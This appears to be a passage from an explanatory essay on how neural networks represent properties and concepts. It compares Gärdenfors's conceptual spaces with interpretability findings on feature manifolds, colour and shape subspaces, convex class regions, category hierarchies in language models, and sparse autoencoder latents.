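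A network might contain such a circle without using it. Engels and colleagues tested this with questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and what month comes four months after January. The models gave these numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekdays and 12 months right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic.

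For the other two models, Engels and colleagues took the activation vector for a word such as "Monday" and found the plane in which the days formed a circle. They moved the vector's position in that plane to where Thursday belongs and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about Thursday. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer still depended on the position's angle.

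They measured the effect in logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next word. They subtracted the logit of the answer that the new day should give from the logit of the original answer, so a negative result means that the new answer is more probable. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average difference was −2.58 with the circle fitted to the prompts and −2.01 with the plane that the autoencoder had found without labels. A difference of −2 makes the new answer about seven times as probable as the original one. In other layers, the autoencoder's plane worked better than the fitted circle. In layer 6 the plane gave −2.32, while the circle fitted to the prompts in layer 8 had almost no effect (0.03).

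The intervention shows that the model uses the circle, and that the circle carries nearly all the information about the day needed for the task. Because it replaced everything else the model encodes about the word with averages, it doesn't show that the day is independent of that other information.

### Why irreducible doesn't mean integral

An irreducible feature sounds like a domain, since both consist of dimensions that belong together. *Knowledge-Driven Semantic Communication Enabled by the Geometry of Meaning* (Wheeler and Natarajan, 2023) formally defines Gärdenfors's domains as containing every combination of values on a set of integral dimensions. The mixture test, which checks for inputs on which some coordinates are inactive, is close to Gärdenfors's verbal criterion that anything with a value on one integral dimension must have a value on the others. For example, anything with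 a hue also has a brightness.

Gärdenfors's theory has no counterpart to the separability test. A place can't have a latitude without a longitude, so the two are integral by the verbal criterion. Engels and colleagues don't count them as one feature, because one can infer little about a place's longitude from its latitude. The colour and sweetness of fruit, by contrast, are correlated but not integral, so a network could encode them as one irreducible feature.

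Colour could be either separable or irreducible. Wheeler and Natarajan point out that the colour domain is shaped like a spindle, because very dark and very light colours can differ only a little in saturation. Brightness and saturation therefore depend on each other, which favours irreducibility. But if a body of text mentioned only colours of medium brightness, most of that dependence would disappear, and the colour feature might become separable even though human vision had not changed. A feature whose values follow a bell curve in every direction is always separable, since one can rotate any such distribution until its coordinates are independent.

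An irreducible feature and the domain it represents can also differ in their number of dimensions. The weekday circle needs two axes in activation space, but position in the week is a single quality dimension, as hue is. A two-dimensional irreducible feature may therefore correspond to only one dimension of a domain.

These mismatches arise because irreducibility depends on how activation vectors are distributed, while integrality depends on what people can ignore. A closer counterpart to Garner's filtering test would measure whether a network gets worse at using one variable when another varies. Engels and colleagues consider a definition of this kind in an appendix, based on whether a representation can be split into parts without changing the network's performance on a task. They chose the statistical definition because the alternative requires a particular set of prompts, and they wanted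 a search that didn't need one.

### Curves and distances

Modell and colleagues plotted the weekday circle in three dimensions and found that it bends out of a flat plane, which a two-dimensional plot can't show. They describe such structures as manifolds, which here means curves or surfaces that have only a few dimensions of their own but may wind through many dimensions of the activation space. They define a feature as a set of possible values with distances between them, which makes it much like a quality dimension or a domain.

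If this is right, then under a simple assumption, distances along the curve in the network are proportional to distances between the feature's values, as Modell and colleagues prove. The assumption is that, once all the vectors are scaled to length 1, the cosine of the angle between two nearby vectors depends only on the distance d between their values. For small d, the cosine is then about 1 − kd² for some constant k. Two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is c are √(2 − 2c) apart, which here is about √(2k) × d. Each short step along the curve is therefore about √(2k) times as long as the corresponding step between values, and the same factor applies to longer paths made of such steps. Straight-line distances need not be proportional, because a straight line can cut across a bend in the curve.

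A learned dimension can put values in the right order without spacing them as expected. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order along the curve (a rank correlation of 0.97), but recent years were too far apart to match ordinary time. The distances matched very well (a correlation of 0.99) when Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years from then until 2019, when OpenAI released the model. On this scale, the stretch from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the one from 1900 to 1909.

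The fit is less impressive than it looks, since Modell and colleagues tried the logarithmic scale only after the ordinary one had failed. Their method also requires guessing the geometry. The distances matched a circle well for dates of the year (0.97), but matched the hue circle less well for colours. In both cases they first had to discard most of the dimensions, including some that also had a clear structure.

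Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a curve of this kind through an entire computation. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires keeping track of how many characters the current line already contains. They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay on a twisting curve. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages.

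So one quality dimension, the length of a line of text, takes up a six-dimensional subspace. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a straight line would have to be enormously long to keep 150 counts clearly apart, while a curve can separate neighbouring counts and keep all the vectors at about the same length. When they removed the six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions became much worse mainly where a line break came next. They could also change whether the model broke the line by moving the vector to the position of a different count.

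Near the end of the computation, the model has to compare the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. If 8 characters are left and the next word needs 10, the line should break. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents these two quantities in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the next word fits from those where it doesn't. Given one place where a line break follows and one where it doesn't, this boundary ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time.

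But both quantities are lengths measured in characters, so in a conceptual space they would be two positions on the same dimension. The model separates them because they play different roles in the decision. Orthogonal subspaces are therefore not enough to show that two variables belong to different domains.

### Colour and shape in the same network

The studies of colour words, weekdays and years each looked at only one domain, so they can't show that a language model keeps two domains apart. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) tested two domains together in vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and compute an activation vector for each patch. Their main example was CLIP, a model already trained to match pictures with captions. They trained it further to classify whether two objects in a picture had both the same colour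 and the same shape. The objects came in 16 colours and 16 shapes.

Suppose a picture contains a red circle and a red square, so the correct answer is "different". If only the network's encoding of the square's shape were changed to that of a circle, the answer should become "same". Lepori and colleagues looked for a subspace that allows this change. They rotated the activation vectors, selected some of the new coordinates and replaced their values with those from another picture. A training procedure adjusted the rotation and the selection until these swaps had the intended effect. They did the same for colour.

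They found independent linear subspaces for colour and shape in CLIP's early layers, and could edit either one without disturbing the other. They report the same separation in DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without captions. This comes close to directly demonstrating two domains, and it provides the separate colour subspace that the invariance test requires.

Lepori and colleagues also gave both objects colour vectors that the network had never produced. In the early layers, the network could still classify the objects as the same when the new vector was the sum of two known colours. It did so less reliably when the vector lay between two known colours, such as red and black, and failed when the vector was random. If the colour subspace were a full conceptual domain, the points in between should work at least as well as the sums.

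The test was also easy. The objects were simple, and the task required the network to compare both colour and shape. Lepori and colleagues already knew which two variables they were looking for and searched for subspaces that fit them. Critics have warned that this search method is flexible enough to find subspaces the network doesn't rely on when it is misused.

*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) tests whether changing a colour has the same effect on the representation of every object, or whether colour behaves like Smolensky's coffee, which had a different pattern in each context. It takes rendered objects through the range of hues and records the activation vectors of several vision networks. As the hue changed, the vectors traced paths with a simple organisation that different objects shared, although the regularity was weaker in regions of real pictures.

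Uselis and colleagues argue that a network needs such regularity if it is to handle new combinations. Suppose its vectors are sums of one part for each factor. Then

h(red cube) − h(green cube) = h(red ball) − h(green ball)

and a linear probe that has learned "red" from cubes will also work on balls. They prove a converse for factors with two values each. One trains probes on a single combination and on others that each differ from it in one factor. If the probes then classify all the remaining combinations correctly, with the same probabilities whichever starting combination one chose, the vectors must be sums of this kind, and the directions for different factors must be orthogonal. Real networks don't meet such strict conditions. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP and two other families of vision networks fit the pattern partially, and that a closer fit went with better performance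 on unseen combinations. But their factors can include objects such as "cat" as well as attributes, so the theorem would separate a cat from its colour just as it separates colour from shape.

Networks may also separate factors because it saves space. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on data with several independent hidden factors. If three factors have ten possible states each, a network that tracks the probability of every combination needs 10 × 10 × 10 − 1 = 999 dimensions, while one that tracks each factor separately needs only 3 × 9 = 27. Early in training, the transformers began to represent each factor in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, even when they had dimensions to spare. This makes it more plausible that ordinary training can produce domains, but the saving depends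 on the factors being independent, and the colour and sweetness of fruit are not independent.

Subspaces can be separate even when no unit specialises, as in the two-unit code for redness and roundness. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small networks on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology and looked for two parts, each needed for only one of two tasks. They scored the separation by removing each part and comparing the damage to the two tasks. For one type of network, the score was 0.00 when the parts had to be sets of units, 0.37 when the axes could be rotated freely, and 0.47 when they could also be oblique.

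In large vision networks, Saha and colleagues separated a "content" subspace, for features such as objects, shapes and layout, from a "style" subspace, for features such as texture and colours. They used pairs of pictures that shared either content or style and differed in the other, much like the pairs in the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues. Pictures that were close together in one of the subspaces tended to share the corresponding content or style. This supports a broad division between shape and colour, although each subspace still combines several domains. Removing a subspace and seeing which abilities suffer would give stronger evidence.

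Independence can also be a matter of degree. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) examines how 12 types of vision network encode two quantities, the number of dots in a picture and a proportion, before and after training on natural images. The researchers measured the angle between the subspaces for number and proportion, then removed the proportion subspace. This impaired a fixed decoder's reading of the number more when the angle was smaller.

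The simplest case shows why. Let n be the direction that the decoder reads for number and p the direction for proportion, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Removing p from an activation vector h changes the decoder's reading by

−(h · p) cos θ

When the two directions are 90 degrees apart, removing p doesn't change the reading. At 60 degrees, the reading changes by half of the amount removed, and at 30 degrees by 87 per cent of it. This resembles the interference that Garner measured in people, but here it depends on the decoder. As long as the two directions are not identical, another decoder could read number along a direction orthogonal to p, and removing p would then leave its reading unchanged. Showing that a network keeps two domains apart therefore requires looking at how its own later layers read them.

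## How do trained networks represent concepts that join several domains?

A network with separate subspaces for colour, shape and taste could recognise apples by combining them. It could instead have a direction for "apple" that represents the category regardless of what those subspaces contain, or it could use both methods. A language model probably needs an "apple" direction, because it can follow a sentence about an apple that mentions none of the fruit's qualities.

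An intervention could in principle tell these cases apart. Write the activation vector for an apple as

h = h_colour + h_shape + h_taste + h_rest

and replace the first three parts with those of a lemon. If the network now calls the fruit a lemon, it was recognising the apple by its properties. If it still calls the fruit an apple, h_rest must contain a separate code for the category. Researchers have mostly come at categories less directly, by measuring the shape of their regions, their place in hierarchies, or the properties that models attribute to them.

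### How convex are the regions?

Gärdenfors predicts that natural concepts cover convex regions. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) uses two scores to test this on the regions of activation space that a network assigns to each class of input, such as pictures of dogs.

For the Euclidean score, they take two inputs that the network puts in the same class and find their activation vectors at some layer. They then place ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two vectors and run each point through the remaining layers. If the network classifies eight of the ten points between two dogs' vectors as dogs, that pair scores 0.8. The class's score is the average over many pairs.

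The graph score allows for curved regions. Tětková and colleagues link each activation vector to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate vectors on that path that belong to the same class. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.

The two scores can disagree. A crescent-shaped region can have a perfect graph score even though the straight line between its tips runs outside the region. In practice, the two scores had a correlation of 0.57.

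Tětková and colleagues applied both scores to five kinds of data. With randomly assigned labels, the graph score is about one divided by the number of classes.

| Data | Classes | Network | Graph score for random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 1,000 kinds of thing | data2vec | 0.001 |
| Wrist movements | 4 levels of activity | A ResNet for motion data | 0.25 |
| Speech | 10 spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.10 |
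| Text | 20 newsgroup topics | RoBERTa | 0.05 |
| Microscope images | 8 types of blood cell | I-JEPA | 0.125 |

Each network first learned from unlabelled data, a stage called pretraining. Tětková and colleagues measured convexity after this stage, using a simple classifier on the last layer to supply the classes, and again after fine-tuning (here, further training on labelled examples). The graph scores were well above those for random labels in all five cases, and fine-tuning generally raised both scores. Photographs scored lower than the other data, but their scores aren't comparable with the rest because the network had 1,000 classes to separate.

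This convexity is guaranteed in the last layer, where the network computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose "dog" scores higher than "fox" at two points x and y. At any point on the straight line between them, each class's score is a mixture of its scores at x and y in the same proportions, so "dog" still scores higher than "fox". The last layer therefore always has a perfect Euclidean convexity score. The convexity scores in earlier layers are empirical findings, because the mathematics allows a deep network to have scattered or bent regions there.

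Tětková and colleagues also asked whether classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning are easier to learn. They compared each class's convexity with its recall (the share of its members that the network labels correctly) after fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score. The supplement to the version in *Nature Communications*, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), reports a correlation of 0.265 across all 1,000 classes of photographs. In a linear fit, convexity therefore accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in recall. It accounts for less than 1 per cent for spoken digits and 69 per cent for wrist movements, though there are only four classes of wrist movement.

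The Technical University of Denmark's own account of the research, *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), states the link more strongly: "the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn". Correlations of this size don't justify that claim. Convexity and recall might both be high because some classes are easy to tell apart, without either causing the other. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports another correlation, between convexity in vision transformers and how closely the networks match human behaviour.

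### Why convexity doesn't reveal domains

A region for "dog" can be convex without being made up of regions in several domains. In the two-unit network, the apple region is convex whether we describe things by their redness and roundness or by the sum and difference of the two, because straight lines remain straight when we switch descriptions. But "apple" depends on two dimensions in the first description and only one in the second, so we can't infer from convexity how many domains a category involves.

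Both scores also use Euclidean distance across the whole activation vector, as if it were a single domain. Gärdenfors prefers to combine domains with city-block distance. The convex regions would then be boxes, and neither score measures whether they are.

The supplement suggests that the graph score simply responds to compact, well-separated clusters. Tětková and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from 100 classes and grouped their activation vectors in 24 ways without using the labels. Across these groupings, graph convexity had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the grouping matched the true classes. If a network clustered red things as tightly as it clusters apples, "red" would score just as high.

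### Categories at right angles

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies how language models arrange categories such as "animal", "mammal" and "dog". It focuses on the last step of the computation, where the model turns its activation vector into a logit for every word in its vocabulary. Each word has a fixed unembedding vector. To get the word's logit, the model multiplies this vector by the activation vector entry by entry and adds up the results.

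Park and colleagues distinguish a binary contrast, a choice between two values such as mammal and bird, from a binary feature, which is whether the output has one attribute, such as being an animal. They require the vector for a feature to change only that feature. Adding the "animal" vector to the activation vector should make animal words more probable without making bird words more probable relative to mammal words.

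This requirement produces right angles. Adding a vector ℓ changes the logit of a word with unembedding vector g by ℓ · g. If adding ℓ_animal must not favour "robin" over "dog", then

ℓ_animal · g(robin) = ℓ_animal · g(dog)

ℓ_animal · (g(robin) − g(dog)) = 0

so the difference between the two words is orthogonal to ℓ_animal. Park and colleagues prove that the same is true of the category vectors. Both ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal are orthogonal to ℓ_animal.

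For example, "animal" might be the vector (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). Each narrower category has the same 2 for being an animal, plus a component at right angles to it. Subtracting "mammal" from "bird" gives the contrast between them, (0, −1, 1), which has no animal component. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms a polytope, a solid with one corner for each alternative.

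To test this, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that each had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and checked it on the rest. Members of a category should score 1 and other words 0. The remaining members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the remaining members' scores fell to about 0.

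On average, adding the vector for the contrast between plants and animals raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 and shifted the balance between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. However, the shift between mammals and reptiles had a standard deviation of 1.2, so for many pairs of words the odds changed by a factor of three or more in either direction.

### Are the right angles trivial?

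Park and colleagues "whiten" the unembedding vectors before measuring angles, stretching the space until the vocabulary spreads out equally in every direction. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* objects that this makes almost everything look orthogonal. Its test included a category of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", which showed the same right angles and polytopes as the animals. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found these patterns even with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

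It is easy to see why if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are words, because whitening can then make all the word vectors orthogonal. Let t, p and j be orthogonal vectors of length 1 for "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The vector for the category is their average, m = (t + p + j)/3. Then m · p = 1/3 and m · m = 1/3, so

m · (p − m) = 0

and "penguin" stands in exactly the relation to this silly category that "mammal" should have to "animal". Gemma 2B has 256,000 words and only 2,048 dimensions, so its words can't all be orthogonal. But random directions in a space that large are nearly so, with cosines typically within about 0.02 of zero.

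Kiho Park replied with extra controls. Pairing each category with a random parent instead of its real one gave cosines far from zero, so high dimensions alone don't explain the right angles. Shuffled vectors still gave right angles, but only because the words for "mammal" were a subset of the words for "animal". When Park and colleagues broke up these subsets by estimating each category from its own random 70 per cent of words, only the real vectors kept their right angles.

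The critics had also complained that joy and sadness appeared orthogonal, although they are opposites. Park pointed out that the critics' plot never used a vector for joy. With a joy vector, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22. The theory should predict a small positive number, since joy and sadness are both emotions and would share that component.

The reply supports treating the right angles as a fact about real categories. It supports this less well for the polytopes, because almost any small set of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will form the corners of a polytope.

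In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) accept that the geometry is real but attribute it instead to which words appear near each other in text. In their data, words that are closer in WordNet's tree occur together more often. For organisms, each extra step in the tree cuts the association to about 29 per cent of its previous value.

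A simplified case with four words shows how this creates a hierarchy. "Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, via "plant", as are "bird" and "fish", via "animal". Any plant is four steps from any animal. Let f₀, f₂ and f₄ be the association at each distance, with f₀ for a word with itself. The variation along the two kinds of contrast is then:

- Plants against animals: f₀ + f₂ − 2f₄
- Birds against fish: f₀ − f₂

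The contrast between plants and animals is larger whenever f₂ is larger than f₄, so the broad division comes first and the finer ones follow. Nava and Wyart prove this order for larger trees and find it in both simple word embeddings and Gemma 2B. Vectors built only from their co-occurrence formula also reproduce the near-right angles between "mammal minus animal" and "animal", so a model can have this geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchies.

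None of this distinguishes concepts from properties. "Scarlet" is a kind of red just as "dog" is a kind of mammal, so Park and colleagues' theorem would also make "scarlet minus red" orthogonal to "red". Their definition of a "concept" covers any variable that the text affects and that affects the output. The theory also leaves out prototypes, since a perfect "bird" vector would give "penguin" and "robin" the same score. Park and colleagues expect real words to scatter around that value, but they treat the scatter as error, whereas Gärdenfors holds that some birds really are closer to the centre of the concept.

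### Hierarchies in earlier layers

Park and colleagues could study only the last layer, and only categories with single-word members. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied earlier layers in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. For sentences such as "Tokyo is part of", they fitted a linear map from the model's activation vector for "Tokyo" to its later vector for "Japan". Reversing the map gave a direction for "part of Japan" among the vectors for cities. They did this for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and tested the maps on branches of each hierarchy that they had not used for fitting.

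In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent 75 per cent of the time. Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the model prefer the new parent in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random directions of the same size. But directions that identify a category don't always change the model's answer. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, they identified the right parent 80 per cent of the time but changed the answer in only 12 per cent of cases.

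Sakata and colleagues found that each subject area, such as places or organisms, occupies its own fairly small subspace, and that these subspaces have a similar internal arrangement. They call the areas "domains", but Gärdenfors uses that word for kinds of property, such as shape and colour. The subspaces separate dogs from cities, but to build "dog" out of properties, a network would need to separate a dog's shape from its colour.

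Sakata and colleagues' results show that categories have directions of their own that can affect a model's answers. Earlier layers might still produce such a direction by combining shape, colour and sound. The experiment can't show whether they do, because it varied the category but not its properties.

### Which properties come with a category?

If a network represents robins as birds, it should attribute the properties of birds to robins. Psychologists call this property inheritance. *COMPS* (2022) tests it in language models with pairs of sentences that differ only in the thing they describe. A robin can fly and a penguin can't, so a model should assign "can fly" a higher probability for a robin than for a penguin. Using two birds matters because a model could distinguish a robin from a table even if it represented little about either.

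Park and colleagues' geometry suggests one way in which inheritance could work. Suppose a model reads "can fly" along a direction w. Then

w · ℓ_penguin = w · ℓ_bird + w · (ℓ_penguin − ℓ_bird)

The first term is the same for every bird, so flight is the default, and the penguin-specific part has to cancel it. Sakata and colleagues found a related effect when they changed only a thing's immediate parent. For example, moving a city from France to Germany should leave it in Europe, while moving it to Japan should put it in Asia. The models' answers about the higher levels partly followed this logic, but success varied by model and subject area.

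But a model could pass such tests with a list of facts about each animal. *COMPS* also uses "property" more broadly than Gärdenfors does, since flying depends on an animal's wings, weight and behaviour.

Steven Schockaert's group at Cardiff University looks for the quality dimensions themselves. In *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*, Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert (2023) found that language models can learn meaningful conceptual spaces to some extent. Fine-tuned BERT-family models matched or beat the largest GPT-3 model, which is hundreds of times bigger, so size wasn't the main factor.

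Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, represent a dimension by a description of an extreme example. To place foods by sweetness, they compare each food's vector with the vector for the description of a very sweet food. They report that this works very well once they fine-tune the model to align such descriptions with the dimensions. Because of the fine-tuning, the result shows that information about sweetness was available in the original network, but not that the network already represented sweetness separately from, say, being a dessert.

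### Where models and people differ

For Gärdenfors, a concept also has a weight for each domain. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, collected ratings that resemble such weights. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words on 18 scales, including how pleasant the thing is, how much people experience it by taste and how much they use their feet for it. They then compared the answers with human ratings.

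The table gives the median rank correlation with the human ratings for each group of scales.

| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |

GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's ratings both matched people's most closely on pleasantness, with correlations above 0.9. For ratings of how much people experience things by sight, the correlation rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues link the improvement to GPT-4's training on images, because correlations rose most on the scales most closely related to vision. That pattern is suggestive, but the two models also differ in ways OpenAI hasn't published.

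These models are now old, and the gap can be narrowed. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later experiment by Wu and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its own ratings. But models still differ from people in another way. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 recent models to repeat two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent gap between the models and people.

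Ratings that give sight a single score are too coarse to separate "red" from "apple". That score covers colour, shape and size, so a property of colour and a concept that joins colour and shape could have the same score. The ratings also come from a model's answers to questions, and the model may use different information when it recognises an apple.

### Small emus and wooden spoons

Combining an adjective with a noun would be simple if each adjective added a fixed vector:

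h(small emu) = h(emu) + v_small

A network could handle "small" by adding the same vector to every animal if it had a suitable size dimension. If one coordinate stored height in metres, a vector that took an emu from 1.7 metres to 1.3 would give a mouse a negative height. If it stored the logarithm of height, a vector that shrank the emu by the same amount would multiply every height by about 0.76, so an 8-centimetre mouse would become a 6-centimetre one.

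"Wooden" is harder to represent with a fixed vector, because people expect a wooden spoon to be large but don't expect the same of a wooden table. A vector that changed both material and size would be wrong for the table, and one that changed only material would be wrong for the spoon. The network would have to adjust the change in size to the noun, using the correlations between domains that Gärdenfors includes in a concept. One could test this by comparing the difference between the network's representations of wooden and metal spoons with the same difference for tables.

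Uselis and colleagues found partly additive vectors in vision networks, but this finding bears only on the simple case, where a property joins a category the network already has. The vector sums don't break "cat" down into shape, colour and other domains.

When a text describes several things, a language model must also keep track of what the text says about each. In "the ball is green and the box is red", adding up the vectors for ball, green, box and red would lose this information. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that language models address facts by order of mention. On this account, a model would link green to the ball because both belong to the first fact, and red to the box because both belong to the second. This resembles Smolensky's scheme, with places in the order serving as roles. It would work equally well for "the ball is a present and the box is a coffin",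 where the text attaches concepts instead of colours. Position helps vision transformers somewhat, since a colour and a shape in the same patch of a picture usually belong to the same object.

### Different kinds or different sizes?

The invariance test could show whether a network represents "red" and "apple" as different kinds of thing, but none of these experiments applies it to both a property and a concept in the same network.

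In the vision transformers studied by Lepori and colleagues, the answer "same" depended on both the colour subspace and the shape subspace. This comes closest to a concept built from separate domains, but the task required using both, and "same" describes a pair of objects, not a kind of thing. A network that sorts fruit might learn to identify most apples by shape alone and never combine the domains.

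Convex regions and hierarchies show that networks represent some categories as broader than others, but this isn't Gärdenfors's distinction between properties and concepts, because breadth has little to do with the number of domains. "Physical object" is broader than "red" and involves several domains, but "scarlet" is narrower than "red" even though both involve only one.

The last layer of a language model is also an unlikely place to find a difference in kind between properties and concepts. In Gemma 2B, "red" and "apple" each have one unembedding vector of 2,048 numbers. The model uses both vectors in the same way to compute a logit, much as first-order logic treats Red and Apple alike. If the model treats the two words differently, the difference must be in how its earlier layers arrive at each word.

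## Do the units found by sparse autoencoders correspond to properties or to concepts?

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search the earlier layers of a network without first deciding to look for "red" or "apple". They then give each latent a label, but the labelled latents may not correspond to the network's properties and concepts, because the training favours economical descriptions, which can mix domains.

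### What the training rewards

One part of an autoencoder, the encoder, picks the amounts z₁ to zₙ for an activation vector h, none of them negative. The other part, the decoder, uses them to build the reconstruction ĥ. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form of the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

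‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared error. S(z) is a penalty on the amounts, often their sum, and λ sets its weight. The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise longer directions and smaller amounts would reduce the penalty without changing the error. Another common design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest amounts for each input.

Suppose that a network represents red by a direction r and triangles by a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose also that every red thing in the data is a triangle and every triangle is red, so the two directions always appear together as h = r + t. The autoencoder can reconstruct this vector perfectly in two ways:

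- With two latents, r and t, each with an amount of 1. The penalty is 2λ.
- With one latent in the direction (r + t)/√2, with an amount of √2. The penalty is √2 λ, or about 1.41λ.

One latent for "red triangle" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than separate latents for "red" and "triangle", and under TopK it frees one of the k places. This benefit doesn't depend on r belonging to the colour domain and t to the shape domain. It would be the same for two dimensions of colour, or for a knife and a fork.

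The sparsity penalty can favour a latent for "blue square" even if colour and shape are independent. Leask and colleagues consider figures in three colours and three shapes, in every combination. Six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can describe any figure with two latents active. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with one, so a dictionary with room for all nine can have a lower penalty. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, 30 latents give a penalty of 3λ, while 1,000 latents give √3 λ, or about 1.73λ. So whether a dictionary contains "blue" or "blue square" depends partly on the size that the researchers chose.

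### One word for many kinds of thing

The word "feature" covers latents of many kinds. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists published examples. Latents in language models respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. Latents in vision models respond to barbers, the shadows of dogs, and foreground or background. In Gärdenfors's terms, the Golden Gate Bridge is an individual and "barber" is a concept. "Foreground" depends on where a thing is in the scene, so it is neither a property nor a concept of the thing itself.

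Labels for colours can be ambiguous too. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions in DINOv2, the vision model trained without captions. The paper describes one pair as "white vs black" in the text and as white and black shirts in a caption. The first label names properties, while the second combines colours with a kind of garment. If most of the pictures that make a latent most active contain shirts, looking at them may not show which label is right.

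Other latents have no simple counterpart in everyday language. For many image classes, such as rabbits, Fel and colleagues found a latent that is active everywhere except on the rabbit, but only when the image contains a rabbit. Someone who looked only at where this latent was active might label it "background".

### Colours and shapes in a toy model

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether autoencoders learn combinations of features. Each input imitated a coloured shape by combining one of two x features with one of two y features, each with a strength between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the inputs into two hidden units. It stored x₁ and x₂ as opposite directions, and y₁ and y₂ as another opposite pair at right angles to the first. The researchers then trained autoencoders on the hidden units.

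The autoencoders mostly learned pairs, such as x₂ with y₁. Surprisingly, they did so more cleanly when the strengths of the two features were independent than when they were always equal. The penalty explains why. If the strengths are a and b, separate latents need a total amount of a + b. Latents along the diagonals need

(a + b)/√2 + |a − b|/√2

which is √2 times the larger strength. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are 1 for the separate latents and 0.94 for the pairs.

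Readers of the study objected that the autoencoders hadn't made a mistake, because nothing in their training data revealed which features the researchers had started with. Anders accepted this for the inputs with equal strengths, which all lie on the diagonals. The objection is fair, but it also suggests that domains will be hard to identify from a dictionary, since a real network's activation vectors don't come with a list of the original features either.

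Anders and colleagues also tried data in which three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. By the same calculation, separate latents should now give a lower loss, 0.63 against 0.77. The autoencoders found them more often, but still not reliably. This failure seems to come from the training process rather than the objective.

### Missing words

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar problem in language models, using the first letter of a word because it is easy to check. "Starts with S" is like a property because it depends on only one aspect of the word. A latent for it should be active on every word that starts with S, whatever the word means.

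In one dictionary for the third layer of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often it is right when active with the share of S-words it detects, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not activate on "short", where a different latent, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", is active instead. This second latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to a probe's "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's is, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

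Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by setting the "short" latent to zero, which made the model much less likely to give S as the first letter. Setting the latent to zero had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

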